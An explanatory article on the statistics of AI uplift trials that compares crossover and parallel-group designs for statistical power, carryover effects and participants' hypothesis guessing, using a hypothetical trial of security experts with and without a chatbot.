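# Crossover and parallel-group designs in AI uplift trials: statistical power, carryover and hypothesis guessing

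## What are crossover and parallel-group uplift trials?

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI system. Suppose a research team wants to know whether a new chatbot helps security experts break into computer networks. The team has 24 experts and two practice networks of roughly equal difficulty. It can assign the experts in two ways.

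A team with 24 experts and two networks to attack can split the experts in half at random. Twelve attack both networks with the chatbot, the other twelve attack both without it, and the team compares the two groups' average scores. This is a parallel-group design (psychologists usually call it between-subject), in which each participant works in only one condition. Alternatively, all 24 experts can attack one network with the chatbot and the other without it, in an order chosen at random for each expert. This is a crossover design. A careful team would also vary which network goes with which condition, so that a difference in difficulty between the networks is not mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

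Both designs give the team 48 attacks, 24 with the chatbot and 24 without, but the team compares them differently. Security experts differ a great deal in skill, so if two or three very strong ones land in the same group of twelve in a parallel-group trial, that can look like an effect of the chatbot or hide one. In a crossover, the team subtracts each expert's score without the chatbot from the same expert's score with it, which removes much of the difference in skill. A crossover therefore usually needs far fewer participants for the same precision. But everyone in a crossover sees what the team is comparing, and carries what they learned in the first session into the second.

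Results from such trials feed into decisions about releasing AI models. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have tied their own commitments to risk thresholds that evaluations are supposed to detect. Most evaluations compare AI systems with each other, but an uplift trial measures what people can do with the system, which is closer to what a regulator worried about misuse needs to know.

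*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. An uplift ratio is performance with the model divided by performance without it, so it depends as much on the people without AI as on the people with it. If boredom or discouragement had lowered the unaided scores by a tenth, the ratio for Opus 4 would have risen from 2.53 to about 2.8 without any change in the model.

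### Uplift and the control condition

Uplift is the difference in performance that AI access causes. Because it can be zero or negative, Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study", still the usual name for this kind of experiment, a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, prefers "treatment effect" as its main term because "uplift" makes improvement sound like the default.

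Random assignment justifies the claim that AI access causes the difference. People who choose to work with AI may well be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, so a simple comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the AI. Assigning access at random leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these matter less as the groups grow. In a crossover, everyone gets access at some point, so the trial randomizes whether each person works with or without AI first.

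The control condition is whatever participants work with when they do not have the AI. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, researchers often give the control group basic internet access. It has become hard to keep AI out of this condition, because search engines now build AI into their results and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. It can also be unclear what counts as working without AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Readers can learn little from an uplift figure unless they know what the control group was using.

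### Designs in which everyone works in both conditions

In a within-subject design, each participant works in both conditions. The crossover is one of several such designs. The simplest is a fixed order, in which all 24 experts work first without the chatbot and then with it. Participants can't learn from the chatbot before the unaided session, but any improvement from practice counts as uplift. With alternation, participants switch between conditions over a longer series of tasks in a set pattern, such as using AI only on the odd-numbered tasks. This spreads practice more evenly over the conditions, but participants can tell which condition is coming next.

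A within-subject design is a crossover when the order of conditions is randomised. In task-level randomisation, each participant brings or receives many tasks, and each task is separately randomised to allow or forbid AI. This suits work that comes in small pieces, such as a programmer's list of bugs, but would be useless for our team with its two networks.

People use the word "crossover" loosely. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019), which extends medicine's standard reporting checklist to crossover trials, cites a review of 72 registry records labelled "crossover assignment". In 17 of them, participants changed treatment during the trial, but the researchers had not randomised them to an order of treatments. The same confusion could easily arise with uplift trials, because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, for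 fairness, offering the control group AI access after the study, and a trial that does so is still a parallel-group trial.

Most medical trials use parallel groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the checklist's current edition, reports that of 1,122 randomised trials from 2012, 953 had parallel groups and 98 were crossovers. Medical researchers' rule of thumb is that a crossover suits a stable, chronic condition and a treatment with a short-lived effect, such as a painkiller for arthritis. A vaccine is unsuitable because it permanently changes the patient before the second period starts. An hour with a chatbot could have either kind of effect, depending on how much the participant learns from it.

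### Period effects and carryover

A period effect is a change between the first and second session that would occur whatever the condition, such as practice or fatigue. Carryover is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second. The two are easy to mix up, and a small calculation separates them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, give an illustrative crossover with ten participants, five in each order, who receive treatments A and B. For present purposes A can stand for working with AI and B for working without it. The average scores are these:

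| Order | First session | Second session | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30.6 (A) | 21.0 (B) | 9.6 |
| B, then A | 22.2 (B) | 30.0 (A) | 7.8 |

Let τ be the true effect of A over B, and π the change that the second session brings regardless of treatment. In the group that had A first, B's scores include π, so A minus B equals τ − π. In the group that had B first, A's scores include π, so A minus B equals τ + π. The average of the two differences is τ, which is 8.7 here. Half the gap between them is π, which is −0.9 because scores fell slightly in the second session. Since the differences vary little from person to person, ten participants are enough for a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 10.2. A fixed-order trial with B always first would have produced only the difference of 7.8, with no way to tell how much of it came from the treatment.

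Now suppose an amount c of A's benefit carries over into the B session that follows. For example, an expert might learn an attack technique from the chatbot and reuse it unaided. The group that had A first then shows τ − π − c, the other group still shows τ + π, and the average is τ − c/2. Randomising the order cancels the period effect but leaves half the carryover in the result, so in this example the trial understates uplift. If using the chatbot instead made people temporarily worse at working alone, c would be negative and the trial would overstate uplift. A parallel-group trial avoids both problems because both groups go through the same sessions and nobody changes condition.

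### What participants notice and believe

Participants' own thinking about the experiment can also bias the results. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what an experiment is about and what the researchers hope to find. Orne's participants wanted the study to succeed and treated working out how to behave in it as a problem to solve. Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish these cues from demand effects, which are the changes in results that beliefs based on the cues can cause.

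Hypothesis guessing is a participant's inference, right or wrong, about what the study is testing. It is usually the step between a cue and a change in results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it together with demand characteristics as a single threat, but there are good reasons to separate them. A participant can miss an obvious cue, guess correctly without working any differently, or guess wrongly and change a great deal. For example, an expert who suspects that the study is about dependence on chatbots might work unusually hard in the session without one.

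An expectancy effect is a change in results caused by what participants believe the AI will do for them. It can occur even when participants aren't trying to please anyone. For example, an expert who is confident that the chatbot will find a way into the network may keep trying for longer.

In a parallel-group trial, people who learn that they are in the group without AI can react in two further ways, both defined in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They may lose heart and try less (resentful demoralisation), which inflates the apparent uplift, or they may try harder to show that they can manage without AI (compensatory rivalry), which shrinks it. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

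### Why blinding fails for participants and works for graders

Drug trials handle most of this by blinding, which means withholding information about who receives which treatment from anyone it might influence. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* traces blinding back to Benjamin Franklin, who showed that mesmerism, a fashionable healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when they were receiving it. The modern equivalent of the blindfold is a placebo pill that looks and tastes like the real one.

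A chatbot has no placebo equivalent. Someone who types in a question and gets a useful answer knows that they have the AI. A dummy chatbot that gave useless answers would fool people for a few minutes at most, and a weaker but working chatbot would turn the trial into a comparison of two AI systems. Researchers can give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, but participants would still know whether they have the AI.

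Psychologists have long faced this problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies*, the psychologist Daniel Simons observes that anyone who uses a brain-training program for ten hours knows what kind of training it was. Simons and three colleagues concluded in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that researchers can credit a difference between groups to the treatment only if both groups expected the same improvement. Few uplift trials could meet that standard, because one group has an AI tool with a strong reputation and the other has a search engine.

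The research team can still blind graders and analysts to the conditions. It can strip names and other identifying data from the work, shuffle it, and give it to graders who have no other part in the study. For analysts, it can label the conditions 1 and 2 in the data until the analysis is finished. These steps matter most where scoring takes judgement, as with a written attack plan, and much less where the outcome is plain, such as whether an expert gets into the network. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's prose style.

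The evidence on how much bias blinding prevents is mixed. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 228 meta-analyses that found exaggerated effects where participants and research teams knew the assignments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites other work that supports this finding, but also several investigations that found no such link. In any case, blinding graders can only make the scoring fair, and a participant without AI who gave up after twenty minutes would still get a low score.

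### What researchers who run these trials report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, out of 53 they approached. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology or biological risk and the rest on subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. All but one of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two arms, one with access to a language model and one without. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The interviewees were mostly American, and only one worked at an AI company, so the findings reflect academic and independent practice more than the trials that developers run in-house.

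The interviewees saw no full remedy for expectancy effects. They mentioned blinding the graders and analysts, but agreed that this is only a partial solution. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose how to treat participants' beliefs. Confidence in the model is a nuisance to remove if a study asks what the model itself contributes, but it is part of the answer if the study asks what happens when people get access to the model, because real users will have that confidence too. The second question seems more relevant to a decision about release, at least if participants' beliefs resemble those of the people the decision concerns. This argument for including the effects of participants' beliefs is weaker when the experiment itself creates those beliefs.

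Recruitment also constrains the choice of design. Researchers cannot recruit actual bioterrorists, so they study students or professionals instead. Other populations are expensive to recruit. One interviewee had studied AI in legal work with law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly". Researchers sometimes respond by choosing a small, carefully selected sample, whose members vary less and drop out less often, though it represents the wider profession less well.

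Trials with specialists can therefore be far smaller than the median of 110. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts in three arms, or about ten per arm if they were split evenly, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight participants in total. With groups this small, chance differences between the people assigned to each can hide all but a very large effect.

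## How many participants does each design need?

A parallel-group trial needs about 126 participants to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation, while a crossover needs about 32 if people perform fairly consistently from one session to the next. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores between participants. If scores follow a bell curve, an uplift of 0.5 SD raises an average security expert above about 69% of unaided experts.

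Both numbers follow from the variance of the estimated uplift, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the team repeated the trial many times with new experts.

### The variance under each design

Suppose N experts take part, and their scores have the same spread σ with and without the chatbot. Let ρ be the correlation between an expert's scores in two sessions. One score predicts the other perfectly when ρ is 1 and not at all when ρ is 0.

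In the simplest parallel-group trial, each expert attacks one network. Each group has N/2 experts, so its average score has variance 2σ²/N. The estimated uplift is the difference between these two independent averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 4σ²/N.

A crossover compares each expert's two scores, which removes lasting differences in skill. If σ² is the variance of a single score and ρ is the correlation between an expert's two scores, the average difference over N experts has variance 2σ²(1−ρ)/N. In a parallel-group trial with N experts split evenly, the difference between the group averages has variance 4σ²/N. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) derives both formulas without assuming normally distributed scores. It concludes from their ratio that a crossover needs (1−ρ)/2 as many people as a parallel-group trial, which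 is a quarter as many at ρ = 0.5. This comparison assumes that nothing carries over between sessions. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that it is enough for the average carryover to be the same in both orders.

A parallel-group trial can recover some of this advantage with a baseline task. Every expert attacks a practice network without the chatbot before the team assigns anyone to a group. The baseline score predicts a share ρ² of the variation in the later score, and adjusting for it reduces the variance of the estimated uplift to 4σ²(1−ρ²)/N. Because ρ is squared, the reduction is small unless ρ is high. At ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by only a quarter.

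### From variance to number of participants

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the usual formula for turning a variance into a sample size. Let V be the variance without its division by N, so that V is 4σ² for the simplest parallel-group trial, and let δ be the uplift that the team wants to detect. Then

N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × V / δ²

Here α is the chance of finding an effect when the AI has none, and 1−β is the power, the chance of detecting an uplift of size δ if it exists. The two z values are the corresponding points on a standard normal curve. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Detecting an uplift of 0.5 SD in the simplest parallel-group trial then requires 7.85 × 4 / 0.25, or about 126 people. The table gives the numbers for other designs and values of ρ, rounded up.

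| Design | Variance | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-group, one task each | 4σ²/N | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| Parallel-group, two tasks each in the same condition | 2σ²(1+ρ)/N | 76 | 95 | 114 |
| Parallel-group, adjusted for a baseline task | 4σ²(1−ρ²)/N | 121 | 95 | 46 |
| Crossover | 2σ²(1−ρ)/N | 51 | 32 | 13 |

Our team can't get more than 24 experts, so it needs to solve the formula for the smallest uplift it would have an 80% chance of detecting. At ρ = 0.5, that is 1.14 SD with one task each in parallel groups, 0.99 SD with a baseline task, and 0.57 SD in a crossover. An uplift of 1.14 SD would put an average expert ahead of 87% of unaided colleagues. A chatbot could be much less helpful than that and still worry a regulator, and the parallel-group trial would probably miss it. The crossover's figure ranges from 0.72 SD at ρ = 0.2 to 0.36 SD at ρ = 0.8. The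 baseline design's figure falls from 1.12 to 0.69 SD over the same range, so even with very consistent experts it does worse than a crossover with moderately consistent ones.

A crossover design reduces the number of participants most when the effect is small. Halving the uplift a team wants to detect quadruples every number in the table, so at 0.25 SD and ρ = 0.5 a parallel-group trial needs 503 people, compared with 126 for a crossover trial.

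*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and false alarms would set bad precedents. This raises the 7.85 in the formula to 13.3, so every design needs about 1.7 times as many people. At ρ = 0.5, the 126, 95 and 32 people become 213, 160 and 54, and the smallest uplift that a crossover with 24 experts can detect rises to 0.74 SD. The guidelines also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD where earlier results give no better guide. With that effect size and the stricter threshold, a crossover needs between 84 and 148 people and a one-task parallel-group trial between 333 and 592. A team with 24 experts can meet the 0.005 threshold only if the AI has a large effect. Otherwise it will have to present its result as suggestive, which the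 guidelines allow.

### The gain from working twice

The ratio (1−ρ)/2 somewhat overstates the crossover's advantage. Shi and Ye compare the crossover with a parallel-group trial that uses only the first session, so each crossover participant does twice as much work. Even at ρ = 0, where subtracting scores removes no difference in skill, the crossover needs half as many people because each of them supplies two scores.

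In the trial that opened this discussion, every expert attacked both networks under either design. The average of two scores from the same expert has variance σ²(1+ρ)/2, so the parallel-group estimate has variance 2σ²(1+ρ)/N, as in the table's second row. A crossover therefore needs (1−ρ)/(1+ρ) times as many people as a parallel-group trial, which is a third as many at ρ = 0.5 and the same number at ρ = 0. The second attack helps a parallel-group trial less when experts are consistent, because the second score then mostly repeats the first.

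A team should count people if experts are hard to find, and sessions if experts are available but charge by the day. At ρ = 0.5, the crossover needs a quarter as many people as the parallel-group design and about half as many sessions (64 against 126). List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a guide for economists to within-subject experiments, points out that an extra round in a laboratory experiment often adds little to the cost. That is true of students who are already at a computer for an hour, but much less so of a professional who needs two days for each network.

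### How consistent are people in practice?

Almost everything in the table depends on ρ, which researchers seldom report. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues had reviewed 12 software-engineering papers with repeated measurements and found the correlation in only one. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (2022), they therefore calculated it for 35 crossover experiments with 930 participants, many of them students, on tasks such as understanding a program or fixing its faults. The average was between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the method of calculation. Small samples don't explain this low average, because experiments with more participants did not show clearly higher values. The result puzzled the researchers because software project managers generally assume that programmers differ widely and lastingly in skill.

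The same paper cites higher correlations. Twelve correlations from three experiments on reading code documents averaged 0.38, one family of crossover experiments averaged 0.47, and studies that give people the same test twice typically find about 0.7. Economists tend to work with values near the top of this range. List simulates a two-period experiment in which lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.045 and noise has a variance of 0.02, which implies a ρ of 0.69. List reports that separate groups need up to four times as many people to detect a small effect. (The formula for two tasks in the same condition gives 5.5 times with these values.) In *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014) simulated field experiments on gift exchange and found that separate groups needed four to eight times as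 many people. With two sessions and one-task groups, that range corresponds to a ρ between 0.5 and 0.75. If ρ is 0.25, as in the software experiments, separate groups need only 2.7 times as many people.

It isn't clear what ρ would be for security experts or virologists. Kitchenham and colleagues suggest that students with the same training may be too alike, and laboratory tasks too simple, for differences in skill to show. Both reasons would make ρ higher among experts with varied careers working on hard problems. But they also suggest that participants may have had too little practice with the method under test, which would apply to any expert new to a chatbot. ρ is also lower when the tasks differ. If one network has a badly written web application and the other has weak passwords, an expert who excels at the first may be mediocre at the second. A team can raise ρ by making the tasks more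 similar, but experts can then reuse more of what they learned in the first session.

Overestimating ρ leaves a crossover trial with too few participants. A team that expects ρ to be 0.7 would recruit 19 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD. If ρ were actually 0.25, a trial with 19 people would have about a 43% chance of detecting the effect, and the team would have needed 48 people to reach 80%. A one-task parallel-group trial does not have this risk because its sample-size formula does not include ρ.

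Companies that run online experiments can estimate the correlation ρ from their records, and *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* reports that it is fairly stable from one experiment to the next. Teams that run uplift trials rarely have such records. List recommends estimating the relevant quantities in a pilot study before choosing a design, but a small pilot can't estimate ρ reliably. In simulations by Kitchenham and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.25, samples of ten people produced a negative correlation 24% of the time. They concluded that estimates only begin to stabilize with at least 60 participants. A team that can find 60 experts for a pilot has much less need of a crossover. It seems wiser to plan for a ρ of about 0.25, since a higher value would only give the trial more power than planned.

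### More tasks or more people?

If experts are scarce, a team can ask each of them to do more. How far this helps depends on why the difference between an expert's scores with and without the chatbot varies from one expert to another. Part of the variation is real, because some experts gain more from the chatbot than others. Let τ, which stood for the average effect in the earlier carryover example, now be the spread of these individual uplifts. The rest is task noise, such as a lucky guess or a bad afternoon, with a spread of σₑ on each task. If every expert does k tasks in each condition, the variance of the estimated uplift is

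τ²/N + 2σₑ²/(Nk)

With k = 1, this reduces to the crossover formula, because τ² + 2σₑ² equals 2σ²(1−ρ). Giving each expert more tasks shrinks only the noise term. It doesn't change τ²/N, which comes from which experts happened to join the trial. Adding experts shrinks both terms.

For an example, keep ρ at 0.5 and suppose that individual uplifts have a spread of 0.5 SD, which makes σₑ about 0.61 SD.

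| Experts | Tasks per condition | Tasks in total | Smallest detectable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 48 | 0.57 SD |
| 24 | 2 | 96 | 0.45 SD |
| 48 | 1 | 96 | 0.40 SD |
| 24 | 10 | 480 | 0.33 SD |
| 8 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.50 SD |

A second task per condition helps considerably, but further tasks soon add little. With 24 experts, no number of tasks would bring the figure below 0.29 SD. Eight experts who complete 1,600 tasks in total give a less precise estimate of the average uplift than 24 experts who complete 96.

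This matters most for task-level randomisation, in which a few people may each do dozens of tasks. An analysis that treated the 1,600 tasks as independent observations of a single common uplift would leave out τ²/N and give a detectable effect of 0.09 SD. That figure would be fair if the team only wanted to know whether the chatbot had helped these eight people. But a decision about releasing a model concerns people outside the trial, so the calculation has to include the differences between individuals.

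Differences in individual uplift are also interesting in themselves, and List counts the chance to observe them as a main advantage of within-subject designs. In one of List's examples, six sports card dealers each quote a price to a man and to a woman. If we count only the first customer each dealer met, the women's prices are $1.67 higher on average. With both customers, the average difference is $10, and we can see that three dealers asked more of the woman, two quoted both the same price, and one asked more of the man.

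An uplift trial with one task per condition can't separate how much the chatbot's effect varies between experts (τ) from how much an expert's scores vary under the same condition (σₑ). An expert who scores higher with the chatbot may have benefited from it or may have had a good day. With at least two tasks per condition, the team can measure the variation within each condition and so estimate τ and σₑ separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report the variance of individual effects, τ², which is another reason to include a second task.

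The guidelines also warn that testing whether uplift differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing the average uplift. If half the experts are juniors and half are seniors, the estimate from each half has twice the variance of the estimate from the whole sample, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. To detect a 0.5 SD difference in uplift between juniors and seniors at ρ = 0.5, a crossover needs 126 people, as many as a one-task parallel-group trial needs to detect an average effect of the same size.

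### When samples are very small

The formulas slightly underestimate how many participants a small trial needs, because they treat the spread of scores as known when the team has to estimate it from the same few people. The precision of that estimate depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. Kitchenham and colleagues stress that a second score from each person adds no degrees of freedom. A crossover with 24 experts yields 48 scores but has only 22 degrees of freedom, the same as a parallel-group trial with 24 people.

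Allowing for this raises the smallest detectable uplift by about 5%, from 0.57 to 0.60 SD in the crossover and from 1.14 to 1.20 SD in one-task parallel groups. With eight participants, the size of the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, the correction is about 20%. The smallest detectable uplift is then about 1.2 SD in a crossover or 2.4 SD in parallel groups, and very few tools have effects that large.

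Dropout also does more damage to a crossover than to a parallel-group trial. List names three conditions that a within-subject experiment must meet beyond those for separate groups: no dropout, no period effects and no carryover. An expert who leaves after the first session has no difference score. If four of the 24 do so, the smallest detectable uplift rises from 0.57 to 0.63 SD, and the result may be biased if they left because they dreaded a session without the chatbot.

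Hard tasks can cause a floor effect. If no expert can get into the network unaided, every unaided score is zero, and these scores can't correct for differences in skill. The crossover's only remaining advantage is that every expert uses the chatbot once, which halves the number of people needed.

The problem is worse when most experts fail with the chatbot too. Suppose the team records only whether each expert gets in, and 20 of the 24 fail both times. Those 20 provide no evidence about which condition is better. Even if the other four all succeed with the chatbot and fail without it, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, the probability that four coin tosses all land the same way. The team would need six such experts to pass the 0.05 threshold and nine to pass the 0.005 threshold. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps, such as finding a vulnerable machine, would yield more information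 from the same people.

### What researchers choose when experts are scarce

Small samples are normal in research on skilled work. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) reports three experiments on a programming tool, with 21, 8 and 21 participants, and cites 10 to 30 as typical for software engineering. Our team's 24 experts would be an ordinary sample in that field. Crossovers are also common there, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas note in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024). *PLanet* (Bielicke, Berger and colleagues, 2026) reports that many experiments with human participants use within-subject designs because separate groups would require large samples.

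The clearest evidence that scarcity of participants drives the choice of design comes from research on explainable AI, which tests whether people benefit when a system gives reasons for its output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Slightly more than 55% of the studies put each participant in one condition, about 30% used a within-subject design, and about 15% mixed the two. Within-subject designs were particularly popular where participants needed professional expertise, such as one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists. The survey also cites a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had no more than about ten experts. Studies with separate groups usually started at around 30 participants and went up to 1,250.

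The survey doesn't compare the results of the two designs, so it can't show whether researchers were right to choose a within-subject design. The formulas imply that even a crossover trial with five radiologists could detect only a very large effect.

Economists are more wary of within-subject designs. List cites a count of 58 studies in the journal *Experimental Economics*, 41 of which used separate groups, and attributes this to the strong assumptions that a within-subject design requires. List recommends within-subject designs without reservation only when they are "stealth" designs, in which participants don't notice the change of condition. The card dealers, for example, met hundreds of customers a day and didn't know that two of them were part of an experiment. A crossover uplift trial is an "overt" design, because participants can tell when they are using a chatbot.

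List's example of an overt design is a study by the economist Uri Gneezy, who asked people to judge a car seller's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both.

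## How does working both with and without AI reveal the hypothesis?

Everyone in a crossover sees both conditions, like the people who saw both of Gneezy's lies. The networks are similar, and the rules and time limit stay the same. Only access to the chatbot changes, so participants can easily work out what the team is testing. Orne noticed that researchers often overlook cues in the procedure itself. If they give the same test before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

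Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, calls this problem sensitization and illustrates it with a study of how lighting affects productivity. Someone who works under one level of light may never think about it, but someone who works under several can notice the change, guess what effect it is supposed to have, and respond to that guess as well as to the light. A researcher can change the lighting too gradually for participants to notice, but can't give them a chatbot or take it away without their noticing.

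### From a guess to a different score

Noticing the comparison biases a result only if the expert also forms a view about which result the team wants, has some reason to help or resist, and can change the score. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, divide the process into awareness, motivation and strategy.

Nearly everyone in a crossover will know what the team is comparing, but not necessarily what it hopes to find. Corneille and Lush distinguish participants who know the hypothesis from those who are mistaken about it and those who have no hypothesis in mind. If an AI company runs the trial, one expert may think it wants a low uplift so that it can release the model, while another thinks it wants a high one to show off the product. Orne expected unclear purposes to produce a variety of guesses and no clear-cut effect on the results, which could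 easily happen in a trial where the comparison is obvious but the sponsor's aim is not.

Orne's "good subject" wants to help the researchers, and participants often asked afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. Corneille and Lush add people who resist, perhaps to assert their independence or because they worry about being judged. Participants who guess the wrong hypothesis may have the opposite effect to the one they intend, whether they are trying to help or resist. Helpfulness seems to be more common. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019), participants who were told which result the researchers expected moved towards it on average.

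People can also respond to cues without wanting to please anyone. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, distinguishes social demand effects from purely cognitive ones, in which participants are only trying to work out what they are supposed to do. Fleming and Zizzo (2014), in *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, gave 64 people £3 worth of café coupons each and asked how many they wanted to put through a shredder. About a third shredded at least one, although this cost them money and couldn't benefit the experimenters. An expert given a chatbot may similarly conclude that the task is to use it, and ask it for commands they could type faster from memory. That would lower their score with AI, even though they were trying to cooperate.

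The last step, strategy, depends on what the team measures. An expert can lower a score by pretending to fail to get into a network, but can raise it only through real effort, and only if they were holding something back. Orne's pilot studies suggest that people in experiments can persist much longer than they otherwise would. Orne's team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and told them to keep working. They were still going when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had to tear up each sheet they finished, yet they still tended to continue for several hours. Asked why, they described the task as something like an endurance test. These were informal studies with three or four people per group, but they show how much people's effort can depend on what they think a task is for.

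Expectations shift ratings more easily than scores. Corneille and Lush use the term "phenomenological control" for unknowingly producing a real experience that fits an expectation. They cite an experiment in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. In follow-up interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. If the team asks how hard each network felt, an expert who expects the chatbot to make things easier may honestly report that it did. Whether the expert got into the network is much safer evidence because it doesn't rely on how the task felt.

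### A first score to work against

In the second session, experts can also compare their progress with their own first session. An expert who spent two hours on the first network without the chatbot and failed may keep going in the second session until the chatbot has made a visible difference. Another expert, who got in with the chatbot in forty minutes, may stop after an hour without it, believing that this is enough to show that the chatbot helped. In a parallel-group trial, neither could adjust their effort in one condition to fit their result in the other, because each expert works in only one condition.

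Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn made a similar argument in 2012, in a passage that de Quidt and colleagues quote. Participants in a within-subject design may expect to follow some pattern across the conditions, or may try to give the answers they believe the experimenter expects. They conclude that "Demand effects are likely to be stronger in a within design". The pattern need not favour the AI, because an expert embarrassed at needing the chatbot may try harder without it. Keeping scores secret until the end of the trial would help only a little, since people usually know whether they got into a network.

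### The size and direction of the bias

de Quidt and colleagues define a demand effect as the difference between what a participant actually does and what the same participant would have done without any wish to please the experimenter. In an uplift trial there is one such shift in each condition, and the estimate contains both:

estimated uplift = true uplift + shift with AI − shift without AI

Suppose our experts would naturally average 60 points with the chatbot and 50 without it, so the true uplift is 10. The table shows what happens if a change in effort shifts their scores by three points.

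| What the experts want to show | With AI | Without AI | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| That the chatbot helps | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| That they can manage without it | 57 | 53 | 4 |
| That they are good at their job | 63 | 53 | 10 |

Experts who want the chatbot to look useful raise the estimate by 60%, and experts with the opposite motive cut it by the same amount. This changes the uplift ratio from 1.20 to 1.34 or 1.08. A team doesn't need to worry much about experts who simply want to impress it, because extra effort in both conditions cancels out of the difference. Effort biases the estimate when experts try harder in one condition than in the other.

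Randomising the order of the sessions cancels period effects but not this bias, because experts who favour the chatbot add six points in both orders. Recruiting more experts doesn't remove the bias either, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around 16.

The bias is smaller if experts don't know about the other condition until the second session begins, because only their second scores shift. With the same motives as in the table's second row, experts who start with the chatbot score 60 and then 47, and those who start without it score 50 and then 63. The estimated uplift is 13 in both orders. Comparing only the first sessions would give the correct figure of 10 on average, but this discards half the data and turns the crossover into a small one-task parallel-group trial.

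If half of the experts favour the chatbot and half resist it, the shifts cancel and the average estimate is again 10 points, but half of the experts appear to gain 16 points and the other half 4. A team could easily mistake this for real variation in how much people benefit from AI. Giving each expert more tasks wouldn't help, because the experts' motives would affect those tasks too.

Zizzo argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push results in the direction the researchers predicted. This is reasonable for an economist who wants to show that an effect exists, because the case for an effect is stronger if it appears even when participants work against the prediction. It is much less reassuring for an uplift trial that informs a decision about releasing a model. An estimate of 4 when the true uplift is 10 could make a dangerous model look safe, which is arguably a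 worse mistake than making a safe model look dangerous.

The three-point shifts are invented, and real ones may well be smaller. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes from experiments in economics that the potential impact of demand effects is limited. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the table's worst case by asking participants for higher choices in one condition and lower choices in the other, and also found small responses.

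### Do separate groups hide the comparison?

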